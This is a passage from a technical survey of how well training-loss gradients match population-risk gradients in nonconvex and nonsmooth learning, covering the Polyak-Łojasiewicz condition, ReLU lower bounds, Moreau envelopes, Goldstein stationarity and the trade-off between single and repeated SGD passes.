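Once n is at least 4k²M²p/μ², the last term is at most half of the left-hand side. Subtracting it gives a distance of at most (2/μ)(‖∇R̂(θ)‖ + g₀), and inserting this distance into the bound on ∇R(θ) gives

‖∇R(θ)‖ ≤ 2(‖∇R̂(θ)‖ + g₀)

The excess risk is then at most (2/μ)(‖∇R̂(θ)‖ + g₀)². Where the empirical gradient is zero, this bound is of order v₀/(μn) and depends on p only through v₀ and the required sample size.

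The 2016 theorem gives a corresponding bound of order τ²p log n/(μn), with τ taken from the noisiest part of the ball. In the earlier least-squares example, the squared gradient noise is 10,000 times smaller at θ₀. For the classifier, v₀ is at most 4C²b²R(θ₀), so the bound based on v₀ is smaller when the best model predicts the labels well.

The sample size M²p/μ² cannot be reduced in general under these assumptions. According to Xu and Zeevi, some simple linear regression problems need that many samples before the training Hessian is even positive definite. For M = 1, μ = 0.1 and p = 1,000, this sample size is 100,000 times a constant. If the population risk has a continuous family of minimisers rather than a unique one, training can end near the one with the largest gap, and a factor of p can return.

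Xu and Zeevi also prove a guarantee for gradient descent if it starts close enough to θ₀ and uses step size 1/M. After t steps, the excess risk is at most the statistical error above plus (1 − μ/(2M))ᵗ times the initial excess risk. For M/μ = 10, the second term falls a hundredfold in about 90 steps. The guarantee does not require the training loss to satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

### Rates of order 1/n²

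If the loss is nonnegative and smooth, a low minimum risk makes v₀ small. A gradient step of size 1/M on one sample's loss lowers that loss by at least the squared gradient norm divided by 2M, and the loss cannot fall below zero. Averaging over samples gives v₀ ≤ 2M R(θ₀). The excess risk at a stationary point is therefore of order R(θ₀)/n plus a remainder of order 1/n², for fixed M and μ. Li, Tang and Liu (2021), in *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*, use this to prove rates of order 1/n² for SGD and for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum. They assume the following:

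- The loss is nonnegative and smooth with constant M on every sample.
- The population risk satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ.
- The sample size n is at least a constant times M²p/μ², up to a logarithmic term.
- The minimum risk R(θ₀) is at most of order 1/n.
- The per-sample gradient at θ₀ has roughly sub-exponential tails.
- The noise in the optimiser's gradient estimates has bounded variance, and the gradients, multiplied by the square root of the step size, stay bounded.

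The rate holds for the average risk of the SGD iterates after about n⁴ steps, which for 1,000 samples is a billion passes through the data. If the training loss also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the rate holds for the final iterate after about n² steps, or 1,000 passes, up to a logarithm. Nesterov's method has the same rate, so acceleration does not improve the bound on the excess risk.

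Li and Liu (2021), in *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning*, obtain a 1/n² rate for losses defined on pairs of samples, as in ranking. The training loss averages n(n − 1) terms, which are dependent because each sample appears in many pairs. They have to remove this dependence before they can apply the localised argument.

The fourth assumption is the most restrictive. For a fixed problem with R(θ₀) = 0.01, the term R(θ₀)/n exceeds 1/n² once n is above 100, and the rate is then 1/n. The assumption holds at every sample size only if the problem is noiseless or becomes less noisy as n grows.

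For the logistic classifier with 0–1 labels that follow the model, the assumptions contradict each other once n is large. The minimum risk is the average variance of the labels, σ(a₀)(1 − σ(a₀)), which is also the average slope of the logistic function at the true scores. If that average is of order 1/n, so is the upper bound on the curvature of the population risk at θ₀, and μ cannot exceed this curvature. The required sample size M²p/μ² then grows at least like n², so a sample of size n is too small.

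This limits what we can conclude from the experiments of Li, Tang and Liu. They trained this classifier with SGD on four standard data sets and found that the test loss fell throughout training. On the largest set, IJCNN, a curve of order log n/n² fitted the excess risk. If the labels follow the model, the contradiction above applies, and if they do not, the derivation of gradient domination fails. They also report similar curves for a small ReLU network on handwritten digits and a recurrent network that detects spam, but the ReLU network is not smooth, and gradient domination has not been proved for either network.

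Algorithmic stability also gives fast rates under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen need a sample size that grows linearly rather than quadratically with the ratio of smoothness to curvature.

### Where gradient domination is only local or fails

Where every Hessian eigenvalue of the population risk is at least η throughout a convex neighbourhood of a minimum, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds there with μ = η. It is harder to extend to the whole parameter set. Xu and Zeevi list matrix factorisation, phase retrieval, mixtures of two Gaussians and networks with one hidden layer among the models that satisfy it, but add that some do so only locally. Phase retrieval and the Gaussian mixture both have saddles, and the condition must fail on any set that contains a saddle. A small gradient can imply a small risk only after the optimiser has left the saddle, and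 a little random noise in its gradient steps can be enough to make it leave.

For neural networks, some known results concern the training loss, not the population risk. Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2021), in *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cite proofs that deep linear networks satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in large regions of parameter space, and that sufficiently wide recurrent networks satisfy it near a random initialisation. These results help explain why SGD can reduce the training loss, but they do not by themselves establish the population condition that Proposition 1 requires.

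The exponent α also matters. The known results for phase retrieval, matrix factorisation and linear residual networks have α = 2, and Foster and colleagues did not know whether the version with α = 1 holds. The α = 1 version removed p from the classifier's excess risk bound, so a bound on the gradient gap without p would not be enough to remove it for these models.

A different failure occurs when the labels do not follow the model. Steps 1 and 2 of the derivation both assume that y has mean σ(⟨θ₀, x⟩) for every x. Without this assumption, the population risk can have stationary points well above the minimum. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020) analyses gradient descent in this setting. If the best single neuron has risk OPT, gradient descent reaches a risk of at most a constant times OPT, plus a small error, when the activation is strictly increasing and has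 bounded slope. For ReLU activations, the guarantee weakens to a constant times √OPT. With OPT = 0.01 and the constants set to one, the ReLU bound is 0.1, ten times the risk of the best neuron, and more samples do not improve it.

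## Loss functions with kinks

Rectified linear units, max(0, t), and the absolute error |y − θ| have kinks, points where the slope jumps. The 2016 and 2018 bounds on the gradient gap require the gradient to change gradually with the parameters, so they do not cover losses with kinks. For these losses, a small training gradient can still imply that a nearly stationary point of the population risk is close by, but the trained point itself is not always nearly stationary.

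### Slopes at a kink

At a kink, a function has a set of slopes instead of a single gradient. The subdifferential ∂g(θ) of a function g at θ is the set of all vectors v for which

g(θ′) ≥ g(θ) + ⟨v, θ′ − θ⟩

up to an error that becomes negligible relative to ‖θ′ − θ‖ as θ′ approaches θ. The members of this set are the subgradients at θ. For g(θ) = |θ|, the only subgradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and at zero every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. A point is stationary if zero is a subgradient there, and approximately stationary with tolerance ε if some subgradient has norm at most ε.

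Kinks do not always prevent uniform convergence. For the loss |θ − z| with a single parameter θ, the slope of the training loss is the fraction of samples below θ minus the fraction above it, so it jumps by 2/n at each of the n samples. The slope of the population risk is the same difference with probabilities in place of fractions. The two slopes therefore differ by at most twice the largest difference between the empirical and true distribution functions. For a million samples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that the slopes differ by at most 0.0033 for all θ at once, with probability at least 99%.

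### A lower bound for a single ReLU

Foster and colleagues study the loss max(0, −y⟨θ, x⟩) with labels y equal to 1 or −1, where x and θ have length at most 1. On a single sample, the loss and its gradient are both zero when the score ⟨θ, x⟩ has the same sign as the label. Otherwise the gradient is −yx, so it jumps as θ crosses the plane where the score is zero.

The n planes divide parameter space into at most about (en/p)ᵖ regions, and the empirical gradient is constant on each. After symmetrisation, a union bound over the regions gives a uniform gradient gap of order √(p log(n/p)/n). Theorem 5 of Foster and colleagues shows that the dependence on p is unavoidable in general. For every n, there are samples on which the Rademacher complexity of the gradients is at least a constant times √(pn), or a constant times n if p exceeds n, whereas for smooth losses of this form it is of order √n.

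Their construction uses p feature vectors. The i-th has a zero in position i and 1/√p everywhere else, and each appears n/p times, with label −1. For p = 1,000, any two of them have cosine similarity 0.999. They are still linearly independent, so for any subset of them, some θ gives positive scores to exactly that subset.

Suppose each sample gets a random sign. The signs within one group of identical vectors add up to about 0.8√(n/p) in absolute value. The sum is positive for about half of the groups, and we can choose θ so that only those groups have a nonzero gradient. All the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the signed sum of the gradients has length about 0.4√(pn). With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, that is about 12,600, compared with at most 1,000 for any θ fixed before the signs are drawn.

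The theorem concerns random signs on chosen data, but the same vectors produce a large gap between the training and population gradients. Suppose the population consists of these p vectors, all equally likely. If θ gives positive scores only to the vectors that the sample contains more often than expected, the gap is about 0.4√(p/n), or 0.013 in this example. But the population gradient at such a θ has norm about 0.5, so training would not stop there.

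With fewer samples than parameters, training can stop at a point where the population gradient is large. For example, with a million vectors and 1,000 samples, there is a θ of length 1 that has negative scores on the sampled vectors and positive scores on all the others. At this θ, the training loss and its gradient are zero, but the population gradient has norm 0.999. The population risk is only about 0.000016, because every score is that close to the kink.

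### Soft margins

Foster and colleagues obtain a bound without p by excluding parameters for which many samples lie close to the kink. The margin of θ on a sample x is |⟨θ, x⟩|/(‖θ‖‖x‖), which is 0 when x lies on the kink and 1 when x is parallel to θ. Given an increasing function φ chosen before seeing the data, θ satisfies the soft-margin condition if, for every t between 0 and 1, at most a fraction φ(t) of the samples have a margin of t or less. With φ(t) = √t, for instance, at most 10% of the samples may have a margin of 0.01 or less.

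Their Theorem 6 holds simultaneously for every θ that satisfies the condition on the training data, which we can check after training. Up to logarithmic factors, the gradient gap is at most a constant times

√φ(4t) + √(log(1/δ)/n)/t + 1/(√t · n^(1/4))

for whichever t makes this smallest.

The proof counts the patterns of zero and nonzero gradients that θ can produce on the training sample. On points with margins above t, linear functions can produce at most n^(1/t²) patterns, up to a constant in the exponent, whatever the dimension. Points with smaller margins can have any pattern, but there are at most nφ(t) of them, which leads to the first term. The last term arises because the proof transfers the margin condition from the training sample to the population and back.

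For φ(t) = √t, the first term falls like t^(1/4) as t shrinks, while the last grows like 1/√t. They balance at about t = n^(−1/3), where the bound is of order n^(−1/12). With a million samples, t is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.32. This guarantee is weak because gradients here have norm at most 1, and reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 10¹² samples. If all margins exceed a fixed amount, the bound improves to order n^(−1/4), or about 0.03 with a million samples.

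High-dimensional data may not satisfy the condition. If the features are spread evenly over all directions in 1,000 dimensions, about 25% of the margins are below 0.01, but the condition with φ(t) = √t allows at most 10%. In the lower-bound construction with p = 1,000, all the margins are about 0.001.

### The Moreau envelope

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018, journal version 2022) compare smoothed versions of the training loss and the population risk. They assume that the loss on every sample is weakly convex with some constant κ, meaning that adding κ‖θ‖²/2 makes it convex. Convex losses and smooth losses qualify, and so does a convex function with bounded slope applied to a smooth one. For example, |θ² − 1| is weakly convex with κ = 2, because adding θ² gives a convex function that equals 1 between −1 and 1 and 2θ² − 1 elsewhere. The loss in phase retrieval with absolute instead of squared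 errors is also weakly convex.

Weak convexity allows kinks only where the slope jumps up, which excludes even a single ReLU with squared loss. The slope of (1 − max(0, θ))² drops from 0 to −2 at θ = 0, and adding a quadratic cannot remove this drop because a quadratic's slope is continuous.

The Moreau envelope of a function g is

g_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of [g(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ)]

The minimising θ′ is the proximal point θ⁺, which balances a low value of g against closeness to θ. If λ < 1/κ, it is unique and the envelope is differentiable, with gradient (θ − θ⁺)/λ. For g(θ) = |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope is θ²/2 between −1 and 1 and |θ| − 1/2 outside, so it smooths the kink at 0. *A Proximal Descent Method for Minimizing Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that a weakly convex function and its envelope have the same stationary points. However, a point can be approximately stationary for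 one and not for the other.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy set λ = 1/(2κ) and assume that the slope of the loss on every sample is at most L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gradients of the two envelopes then differ by at most a constant times

L √(p log(rκn/δ)/n)

at every θ in a ball of radius r.

1. To find the proximal point of a fixed θ, we minimise the training loss plus κ‖θ′ − θ‖². This sum is convex with curvature at least κ, so replacing one training sample moves its minimiser by at most 2L/(κn).
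2. Because the minimiser is so stable, its expected distance from the population's proximal point is at most 2L/(κ√n). The gradient of the envelope is 2κ times the distance from θ to its proximal point, so the expected gap between the envelope gradients is at most 4L/√n. With L = 1 and a million samples, that is 0.004 in any dimension.
3. Moving θ by some distance moves its proximal point by at most twice as much. The envelope gradients therefore change gradually even though the gradients of the loss do not, and a grid over the ball extends the bound to every θ. The grid adds the factor √p.

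For losses that depend on θ only through a linear predictor, the loss values converge at the rate 1/√n regardless of the dimension p. The envelope gradients then converge at least as fast as n^(−1/4), because their error is at most on the order of the square root of the error in the loss values. This rate is smaller than √(p/n) when p exceeds √n, which is 1,000 parameters for a million samples. Davis and Drusvyatskiy leave open whether the rate can be improved to 1/√n.

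According to *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4))* (2018), k steps of the stochastic subgradient method, which is SGD with subgradients, reduce the envelope gradient of the training loss to order k^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. As with ordinary gradients, reducing it far below the gap between the envelope gradients of the training loss and the population risk adds little.

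### A stationary point nearby

Suppose that the envelope gradient of the population risk at the trained θ has norm at most ε. Then the proximal point θ⁺ has three properties:

- It is at most λε away from θ.
- The population risk has a subgradient of norm at most ε there.
- The population risk is no higher there than at θ.

So a nearly stationary point θ⁺ lies close to θ, but θ itself may be far from stationary. For the function |θ| with λ = 1, the envelope gradient at θ = 0.001 is 0.001, while the slope is 1 and the nearby stationary point is 0. In general we cannot compute θ⁺, because its definition involves the unknown population risk.

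This explains why the bound is compatible with the ReLU example where the population gradient had norm 0.999. Lowering every score by slightly more than 0.000016 makes them all negative, and a step of about that length is enough. The population gradient is zero at the new point.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy also express their result through the graph of the subdifferential, the set of all pairs (θ, v) in which v is a subgradient at θ. At θ = 0.005, the functions |θ| and |θ − 0.01| have slopes 1 and −1. But their subdifferential graphs have the same shape, shifted by 0.01, so every pair on one graph lies within 0.01 of a pair on the other. For weakly convex losses, each pair (θ, v) on the training loss's graph has a corresponding pair (θ′, v′) on the population loss's graph, and vice versa. Up to logarithmic factors, θ and θ′ differ by at most order (L/κ)√(p/n), and v and v′ by at most order L√(p/n),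 for θ and v in a bounded region.

A nearby stationary point is enough if only the risk matters, since the risk changes little over a short distance, but some applications need a small slope at the reported point itself. Areces and colleagues give the example of prediction intervals that extend a distance τ on either side of a model's prediction. One can choose τ by minimising a loss whose population slope is the probability that the interval contains the true value, minus a target of, say, 90%. If the slope at the chosen τ is within 0.01 of zero, the interval contains the true value at least 89% of the time. Suppose the model's errors all have absolute values between 0.999 and 1. Then τ = 0.998 is within 0.002 of the best choice, but the interval never contains the true value.

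### Why subgradients can fail to converge

With one parameter, the slopes of the absolute loss converged uniformly. In two or more dimensions, uniform convergence can fail even for convex losses. Areces and colleagues cite a two-dimensional construction by Tian and Royset that uses convex losses with slope at most 1. At every sample size, with probability one, the training and population subdifferentials are at least 1/2 apart at some point that depends on the sample.

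Proposition 1 of Areces and colleagues shows that such a point can also minimise the training loss. It is the basis of the earlier coin-flip example. Call the directions u₁, u₂, …, each of length 1, and let zⱼ be 1 if a sample's coin for uⱼ shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. The loss is

ℓ(θ; z) = max over j of zⱼ · max(0, ⟨θ, uⱼ⟩ − 1)

No direction is a limit of the others, so the inner products of uⱼ with all the other directions stay below some number Δⱼ < 1. The proof has four steps:

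1. The coin for a given direction shows tails in all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are infinitely many independent coins, this happens for at least one direction uⱼ with probability one.
2. Take θ = tuⱼ with t between 1 and 1/Δⱼ. For every other direction uᵢ, the inner product ⟨θ, uᵢ⟩ is at most tΔⱼ, which is below 1. Only uⱼ can therefore contribute to the loss, both at θ and in a small neighbourhood around it.
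3. Since zⱼ = 0 in every sample, the training loss is zero throughout this neighbourhood. So θ is a global minimiser with an empirical gradient of zero.
4. On a fresh sample, zⱼ is 1 with probability one half. The population risk near θ is therefore (⟨θ, uⱼ⟩ − 1)/2, and its gradient is uⱼ/2, which has norm 0.5.

A larger sample only makes the proof use a direction further along the list.

The bad minimisers occupy a very small region. If the directions lie in the plane at angles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … radians, then with twenty samples the first direction that shows only tails is typically around the millionth. Its nearest neighbour is about 10⁻¹² radians away, so t can exceed 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The bad minimiser is therefore within that distance of the unit disc, where the population gradient is zero. An optimiser is unlikely to end there by chance, but a guarantee for every training minimiser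 must cover it.

Areces and colleagues construct a harder version in which every neighbourhood of a population minimiser contains an open set where the population gradient is large but a proximal step on the training loss does not move θ. Training to a minimum and then taking a proximal step is therefore not a reliable way to find a stationary point.

### Conditions that restore uniform convergence

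Areces and colleagues describe two results that rule out these examples by restricting the losses. Shapiro and Xu proved that subdifferentials converge uniformly for convex losses if the population risk is differentiable. The coin-flip example violates this condition because its population risk also has kinks.

With one parameter, the reason is simple. A differentiable convex function has a continuous slope, so we can choose grid points such that the population slope rises by at most 0.01 from each one to the next. If the training slope is within 0.01 of the population slope at every grid point, the gap is at most 0.02 everywhere, because the slope of a convex function never decreases.

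This argument needs convexity. Suppose the loss on a sample is θ plus small triangular bumps on infinitely many disjoint intervals between 0 and 1. The sides of each bump have slopes 1 and −1, and an independent fair coin flip for each bump and each sample decides whether the bump points up or down. The bumps cancel on average, so the population risk is θ, which has slope 1 everywhere. But in any finite training set, with probability 1, some bump points up for every sample. On that bump's falling side, its slope of −1 cancels the slope of θ, so the training loss is flat.

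Ruan's result covers weakly convex losses whose subdifferentials have a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a set of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the single ReLU, the rule is whether ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive, and the VC dimension is p. When n is much larger than p, the rules can produce only a small share of the 2ⁿ possible patterns, as in the earlier count of regions. In the coin-flip example, the VC dimension is infinite because each direction has its own independent coin.

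### Testing candidates on a second sample

Areces and colleagues do not restrict the losses beyond convexity and a moment condition on their slopes. Instead, they change the procedure:

1. Draw two independent samples of size n.
2. Minimise the training loss on the first sample plus the penalty n^(−1/4)‖θ‖²/2. As n grows, the result approaches θ₀, the shortest minimiser of the population risk.
3. Draw √n random points from a ball of fixed radius around this result.
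4. From each point, take a proximal step on the first training loss, staying within the ball.
5. At each of the resulting candidates, find the smallest subgradient of the training loss on the second sample. Return the candidate for which it is smallest.

They prove that the smallest population subgradient at the returned point tends to zero in probability.

The proximal step is useful because it can land exactly on a kink. A random point has zero probability of being the stationary point of |θ|, but a proximal step with λ = 1 moves every point between −1 and 1 to it. The main theorem of Areces and colleagues generalises this. With probability tending to one as n grows, the starting points from which the step reaches a nearly stationary point of the population risk fill at least a volume that does not depend on n. If they fill 1% of the ball and n is a million, the chance that all 1,000 draws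 miss them is about 0.00004.

The second sample is used to test which candidates are good. Because the candidates do not depend on this sample, convergence at each fixed point, combined with a union bound over the √n candidates, is enough. The probability that the test is wrong by more than ε at one or more candidates is at most of order L²p/(√n ε²), where L² is now the expected squared slope. For p = 2, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and a million samples, this bound is 0.2 times a constant.

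The theorem gives no rate, because the volume depends on the unknown distribution and the proof does not bound it from below. Areces and colleagues leave open whether any procedure can work uniformly well over all distributions when the losses have bounded slope. In two cases the penalised minimiser from step 2 is already enough. If the population subdifferential at θ₀ contains a ball around zero, as for |θ|, and a slightly stronger moment condition holds, the penalised minimiser eventually equals θ₀. If the population risk is differentiable at θ₀, the penalised minimiser becomes stationary in the limit, provided the penalty shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

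### Averaging gradients over a small ball

Most ReLU networks have losses that are neither convex nor weakly convex. For losses that only have bounded slope, *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (2026) notes that there may be no fixed number of evaluations that guarantees a small subgradient at the reported point. Researchers therefore often use a condition that Goldstein introduced in 1977. A point θ is Goldstein stationary with radius a and tolerance ε if some weighted average of gradients at points within distance a of θ has norm at most ε. For the loss |θ|, every point within distance a of zero meets this condition with ε = 0, because the gradients −1 and 1 average to zero.

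Goldstein stationarity guarantees less than a small envelope gradient does, because there may be no nearly stationary point nearby. For example, let g(x, y) = e^(1000x) sin(1000y)/1000. Its gradients at (0, 0) and (0, π/1000) are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to zero, so the midpoint is Goldstein stationary with radius 0.0016 and tolerance zero. The gradient norm at any point is e^(1000x), which is at least 0.2 everywhere within 0.0016 of the midpoint, so no point that close is nearly stationary.

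The advantage is that optimisers can reach such points. If L and the initial excess loss are of order one, the best methods need on the order of 1/(aε³) gradient evaluations, or 100,000 for a = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves a matching lower bound and shows that gradient noise does not affect the rate, whereas it does for smooth losses.

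Kornowski, Liu and Talwar (2024) state in *Improved Sample Complexity for Private Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that a Goldstein-stationary point of the training loss is also Goldstein-stationary for the population risk, with the same radius and a tolerance larger by order L√(p/n), up to logarithms (Proposition 5.1). The proposition requires only that the loss on every sample has slope at most L and that the output lies in a bounded set.

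These assumptions are not sufficient. In the example with triangular bumps, every loss has slope at most 2. However large the sample, the training loss is flat on one side of some bump, so points there are Goldstein stationary with tolerance zero at every radius. The population risk has slope 1 everywhere, so every average of its gradients is also 1.

The conclusion still holds for algorithms that work on a smoothed training loss, such as those of Kornowski and colleagues. They replace the loss at θ with its average over a ball of radius a around θ. This averages out very narrow bumps and gives a loss with a smoothness constant of order L√p/a. The grid argument from 2016 then applies, and the smoothness constant enters the bound only through the logarithm. For fixed a, the gradients of the smoothed training loss and the smoothed population risk differ by at most order L√(p log n / n) everywhere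 in a bounded set.

Suppose that at some point, a weighted average of smoothed training gradients within distance a has norm ε. The same average of smoothed population gradients then has norm at most ε plus the gap. Each smoothed population gradient averages population gradients within a further distance a, so the point is Goldstein stationary for the population risk with radius 2a and tolerance ε plus the gap. With L = 1 and 1,000 parameters, reducing the gap to 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples, times a logarithmic factor. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* bounds population Goldstein stationarity through algorithmic stability instead.

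An algorithm that uses each sample once does not need a uniform bound, because each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Such an algorithm needs on the order of 1/(aε³) samples in any dimension, compared with p/ε² for one that reuses its data. By these bounds, reusing data saves samples only if p is below 1/(aε), which is 1,000 for a = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

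## SGD over repeated passes through the data

An optimiser that uses each training sample only once does not need a uniform bound on the gradient gap, but most training runs go through the data many times. Whether the later passes lower our bound on the population gradient norm depends on the number of parameters p and how far SGD moves from its starting point.

### The standard guarantee

At step t, SGD moves from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − hgₜ, where h is the step size and gₜ is the gradient on one randomly drawn sample. Suppose that the expected value of gₜ is the gradient of some function F, that F is smooth with constant M, and that the variance of gₜ, summed over its entries, is at most v. For h ≤ 1/M, the expected value of F after the step is at most

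F(θₜ) − (h/2)‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + Mh²v/2

The last term is the cost of the noise. As for gradient descent, the total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the difference between the starting value of F and its lowest value. The average expected squared gradient norm over T steps is therefore at most

2Δ/(hT) + Mhv

A longer step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best choice, h = √(2Δ/(MvT)), gives 2√(2ΔMv/T). The squared norm falls like 1/√T and the norm like T^(−1/4), the rate Arjevani and colleagues proved optimal. The guarantee holds for an iterate picked at random from θ₁, …, θ_T, and the last iterate may be worse.

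During a first pass over the data, F is the population risk. Each sample is new and independent of θₜ, so the expected value of gₜ is the population gradient. T can be at most n, and the population gradient norm is of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. If SGD instead draws each sample at random from the n stored ones, F is the training loss. T can then be as large as we like, but to bound the population gradient norm we have to add the gap between the training and population gradients.

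It is hard to check in advance that the variance stays below v along the whole path. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions*, remove this condition for fresh samples and nonnegative smooth losses of a linear predictor. The squared gradient norm of such a loss is at most 2M times its value, so a step of size hₜ changes the risk, on average, to at most

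(1 + M²hₜ²) R(θₜ) − hₜ‖∇R(θₜ)‖²

If the squares of the step sizes add up to 1 and M = 1, the factors in front of R(θₜ) multiply to at most e, so the expected risk never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting value. The squared gradient norm still converges at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The result also covers predictors with infinitely many parameters.

### One pass or many with a million samples

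Suppose n is a million and all constants, including v and the noise scale τ, equal one. The bound on the population gradient norm after one pass is then 0.032. For repeated passes, the bound is T^(−1/4) plus the uniform gap √(p log n / n). This gap is 0.026 for 50 parameters and 0.12 for 1,000. It reaches 0.032 near p = 70, and with more parameters than that, further training cannot bring the repeated-pass bound below the one-pass bound.

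Even at p = 50, the advantage of further passes appears slowly. The optimisation error matches the gap after about two million steps, or two passes, but their sum is then 0.053. The sum falls below 0.032 only after about 1,200 passes.

Setting both v and τ to one assumes that most of the gradient noise lies in a few directions. If the noise has variance one in every direction, v equals p and the optimisation error is p^(1/4) times larger, but the 2016 gap bound stays the same because it already allows for such noise. The gap bound alone then equals the one-pass bound at about 5,200 parameters instead of about 70. The table shows how many passes SGD needs before the repeated-pass bound is smaller.

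| Parameters | Uniform gap | One pass, v = 1 | Passes needed, v = 1 | One pass, v = p | Passes needed, v = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 7 | 0.056 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 1,200 | 0.084 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.032 | never | 0.18 | 76 |

This comparison is between upper bounds, and a tighter bound on the gap changes it. For the logistic classifier with features of length 1 and weights of length up to 10, the 2018 gap bound of 0.015 holds for any number of parameters p, so repeated passes give the smaller bound after about 13 passes.

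### Variance reduction

One pass can achieve a better rate than n^(−1/4) if the optimiser reuses its previous gradient estimates. SPIDER starts each phase by averaging many fresh gradients. At each later step, it updates this estimate by adding the average of ∇ℓ(θₜ; z) − ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁; z) over a few fresh samples z. When θₜ and θₜ₋₁ are close and the loss is smooth on every sample, these differences are small and add little noise.

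With a target gradient norm of ε = 0.01 and all constants set to one, each phase starts with a batch of 1/ε² = 10,000 samples and lasts 1/ε = 100 steps. Each step has length ε and uses 100 new samples, so it adds at most ε²/100 = ε³ to the variance of the estimate. Over 100 steps this adds up to at most ε², as much as the first batch contributes. About 1/ε² = 10,000 steps, or 100 phases, are enough to bring the gradient down to order ε, so the method uses about two million samples, compared with 100 million for plain SGD.

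In general, the number of samples grows like 1/ε³ rather than 1/ε⁴, so one pass gives a gradient norm of order n^(−1/3). For a million samples that is 0.01, and with v = 1 the uniform gap is smaller only for seven parameters or fewer. In *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization*, Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022) prove this rate for a version that also adds noise to protect the privacy of individual samples. For a fixed privacy level, this noise adds a term of order (√p/n)^(1/2), or about 0.006 with 1,000 parameters. They also prove a lower bound of order 1/√n, even for a single parameter, which leaves the best achievable gradient norm for a million samples between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. They know of no stronger lower bound for nonconvex losses. For gradient noise with infinite variance, *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic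 Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of samples that gradient-based methods need and shows that a variance-reduced method with momentum matches them in expectation.

### How far the iterates travel

The repeated-pass bound applies only while the iterates stay in the ball where the gap bound holds, and SGD does not guarantee that they will. If every gradient has norm at most 1 and the step sizes are 1/√t, adding up the step lengths shows only that SGD ends within distance 2,000 of its starting point after a million steps.

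Moving θ back to the nearest point of the ball whenever it leaves would remove the guarantee of a small training gradient, because the run may then settle at a boundary point where the gradient is large. Madden and colleagues considered this approach and decided against it.

Lei and Tang (2021), in *Learning rates for stochastic gradient descent with nonconvex objectives*, show that SGD does not travel nearly as far as the crude estimate suggests. They assume that the loss is smooth on every sample, that the gradient noise has bounded variance along the path, and that √hₜ times the norm of every per-sample gradient at θₜ stays below a constant. With hₜ proportional to 1/√t, the last condition lets the gradients grow like t^(1/4). This is weaker than a fixed bound on the gradients, but it still depends on the path SGD takes, which is unknown in advance.

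Let eₜ = gₜ − ∇R̂(θₜ) be the noise and U = h₁ + … + h_T the total step size. The displacement after T steps is −∑ₜ hₜ∇R̂(θₜ) − ∑ₜ hₜeₜ.

1. By the same argument as in the standard guarantee, the sum of hₜ‖∇R̂(θₜ)‖² stays bounded if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Lei and Tang prove this with high probability and not just on average.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the sum of hₜ∇R̂(θₜ) is at most √U times the square root of the sum in step 1.
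3. The noise terms have mean zero given the past, so they partly cancel, as in a random walk. Their sum has a typical length of √v times the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes.

The distance from the start is therefore of order √U, up to logarithmic factors. For step sizes 1/√t and a million steps, U is about 2,000 and √U is about 45.

### When to stop

A larger radius matters because smoothness alone allows the per-sample gradients to grow in proportion to it. Lei and Tang bound the uniform gap over a ball of radius r by a constant times

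(Mr + G₀) √((p + log(1/δ))/n)

where G₀ is the largest norm of a per-sample gradient at the starting point. Their proof expands the squared length of the signed sum of gradients into products of pairs, which removes the factor log n from the 2016 bound. The constant is large, however. With 50 parameters, a million samples, δ = 0.01 and Mr + G₀ = 1, the bound is 0.28. Keeping the constant in the one-pass bound raises it only from 0.032 to 0.053, so the earlier comparison, with all constants set to one, favours repeated passes.

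With r of order √U, the squared gap is of order Up/n, while the average squared training gradient is of order 1/U. Training longer therefore increases the gap and shrinks the training gradient. The two squared terms balance when U is of order √(n/p), where both are of order √(p/n), so the population gradient norm is of order (p/n)^(1/4).

For step sizes proportional to 1/√t, this means stopping after about n/p steps. With a million samples and 50 parameters, that is 20,000 steps, or 2% of one pass, and the bound is 0.084. SGD that reads 20,000 fresh samples once has the same guarantee, 20,000^(−1/4) = 0.084, without a uniform bound, and continuing through all million samples lowers it to 0.032. For losses that depend on θ only through a linear predictor, Lei and Tang remove p from both the rate and the stopping time. The stopping time is then of order n steps, and the rate is n^(−1/4), the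 same as for a single pass.

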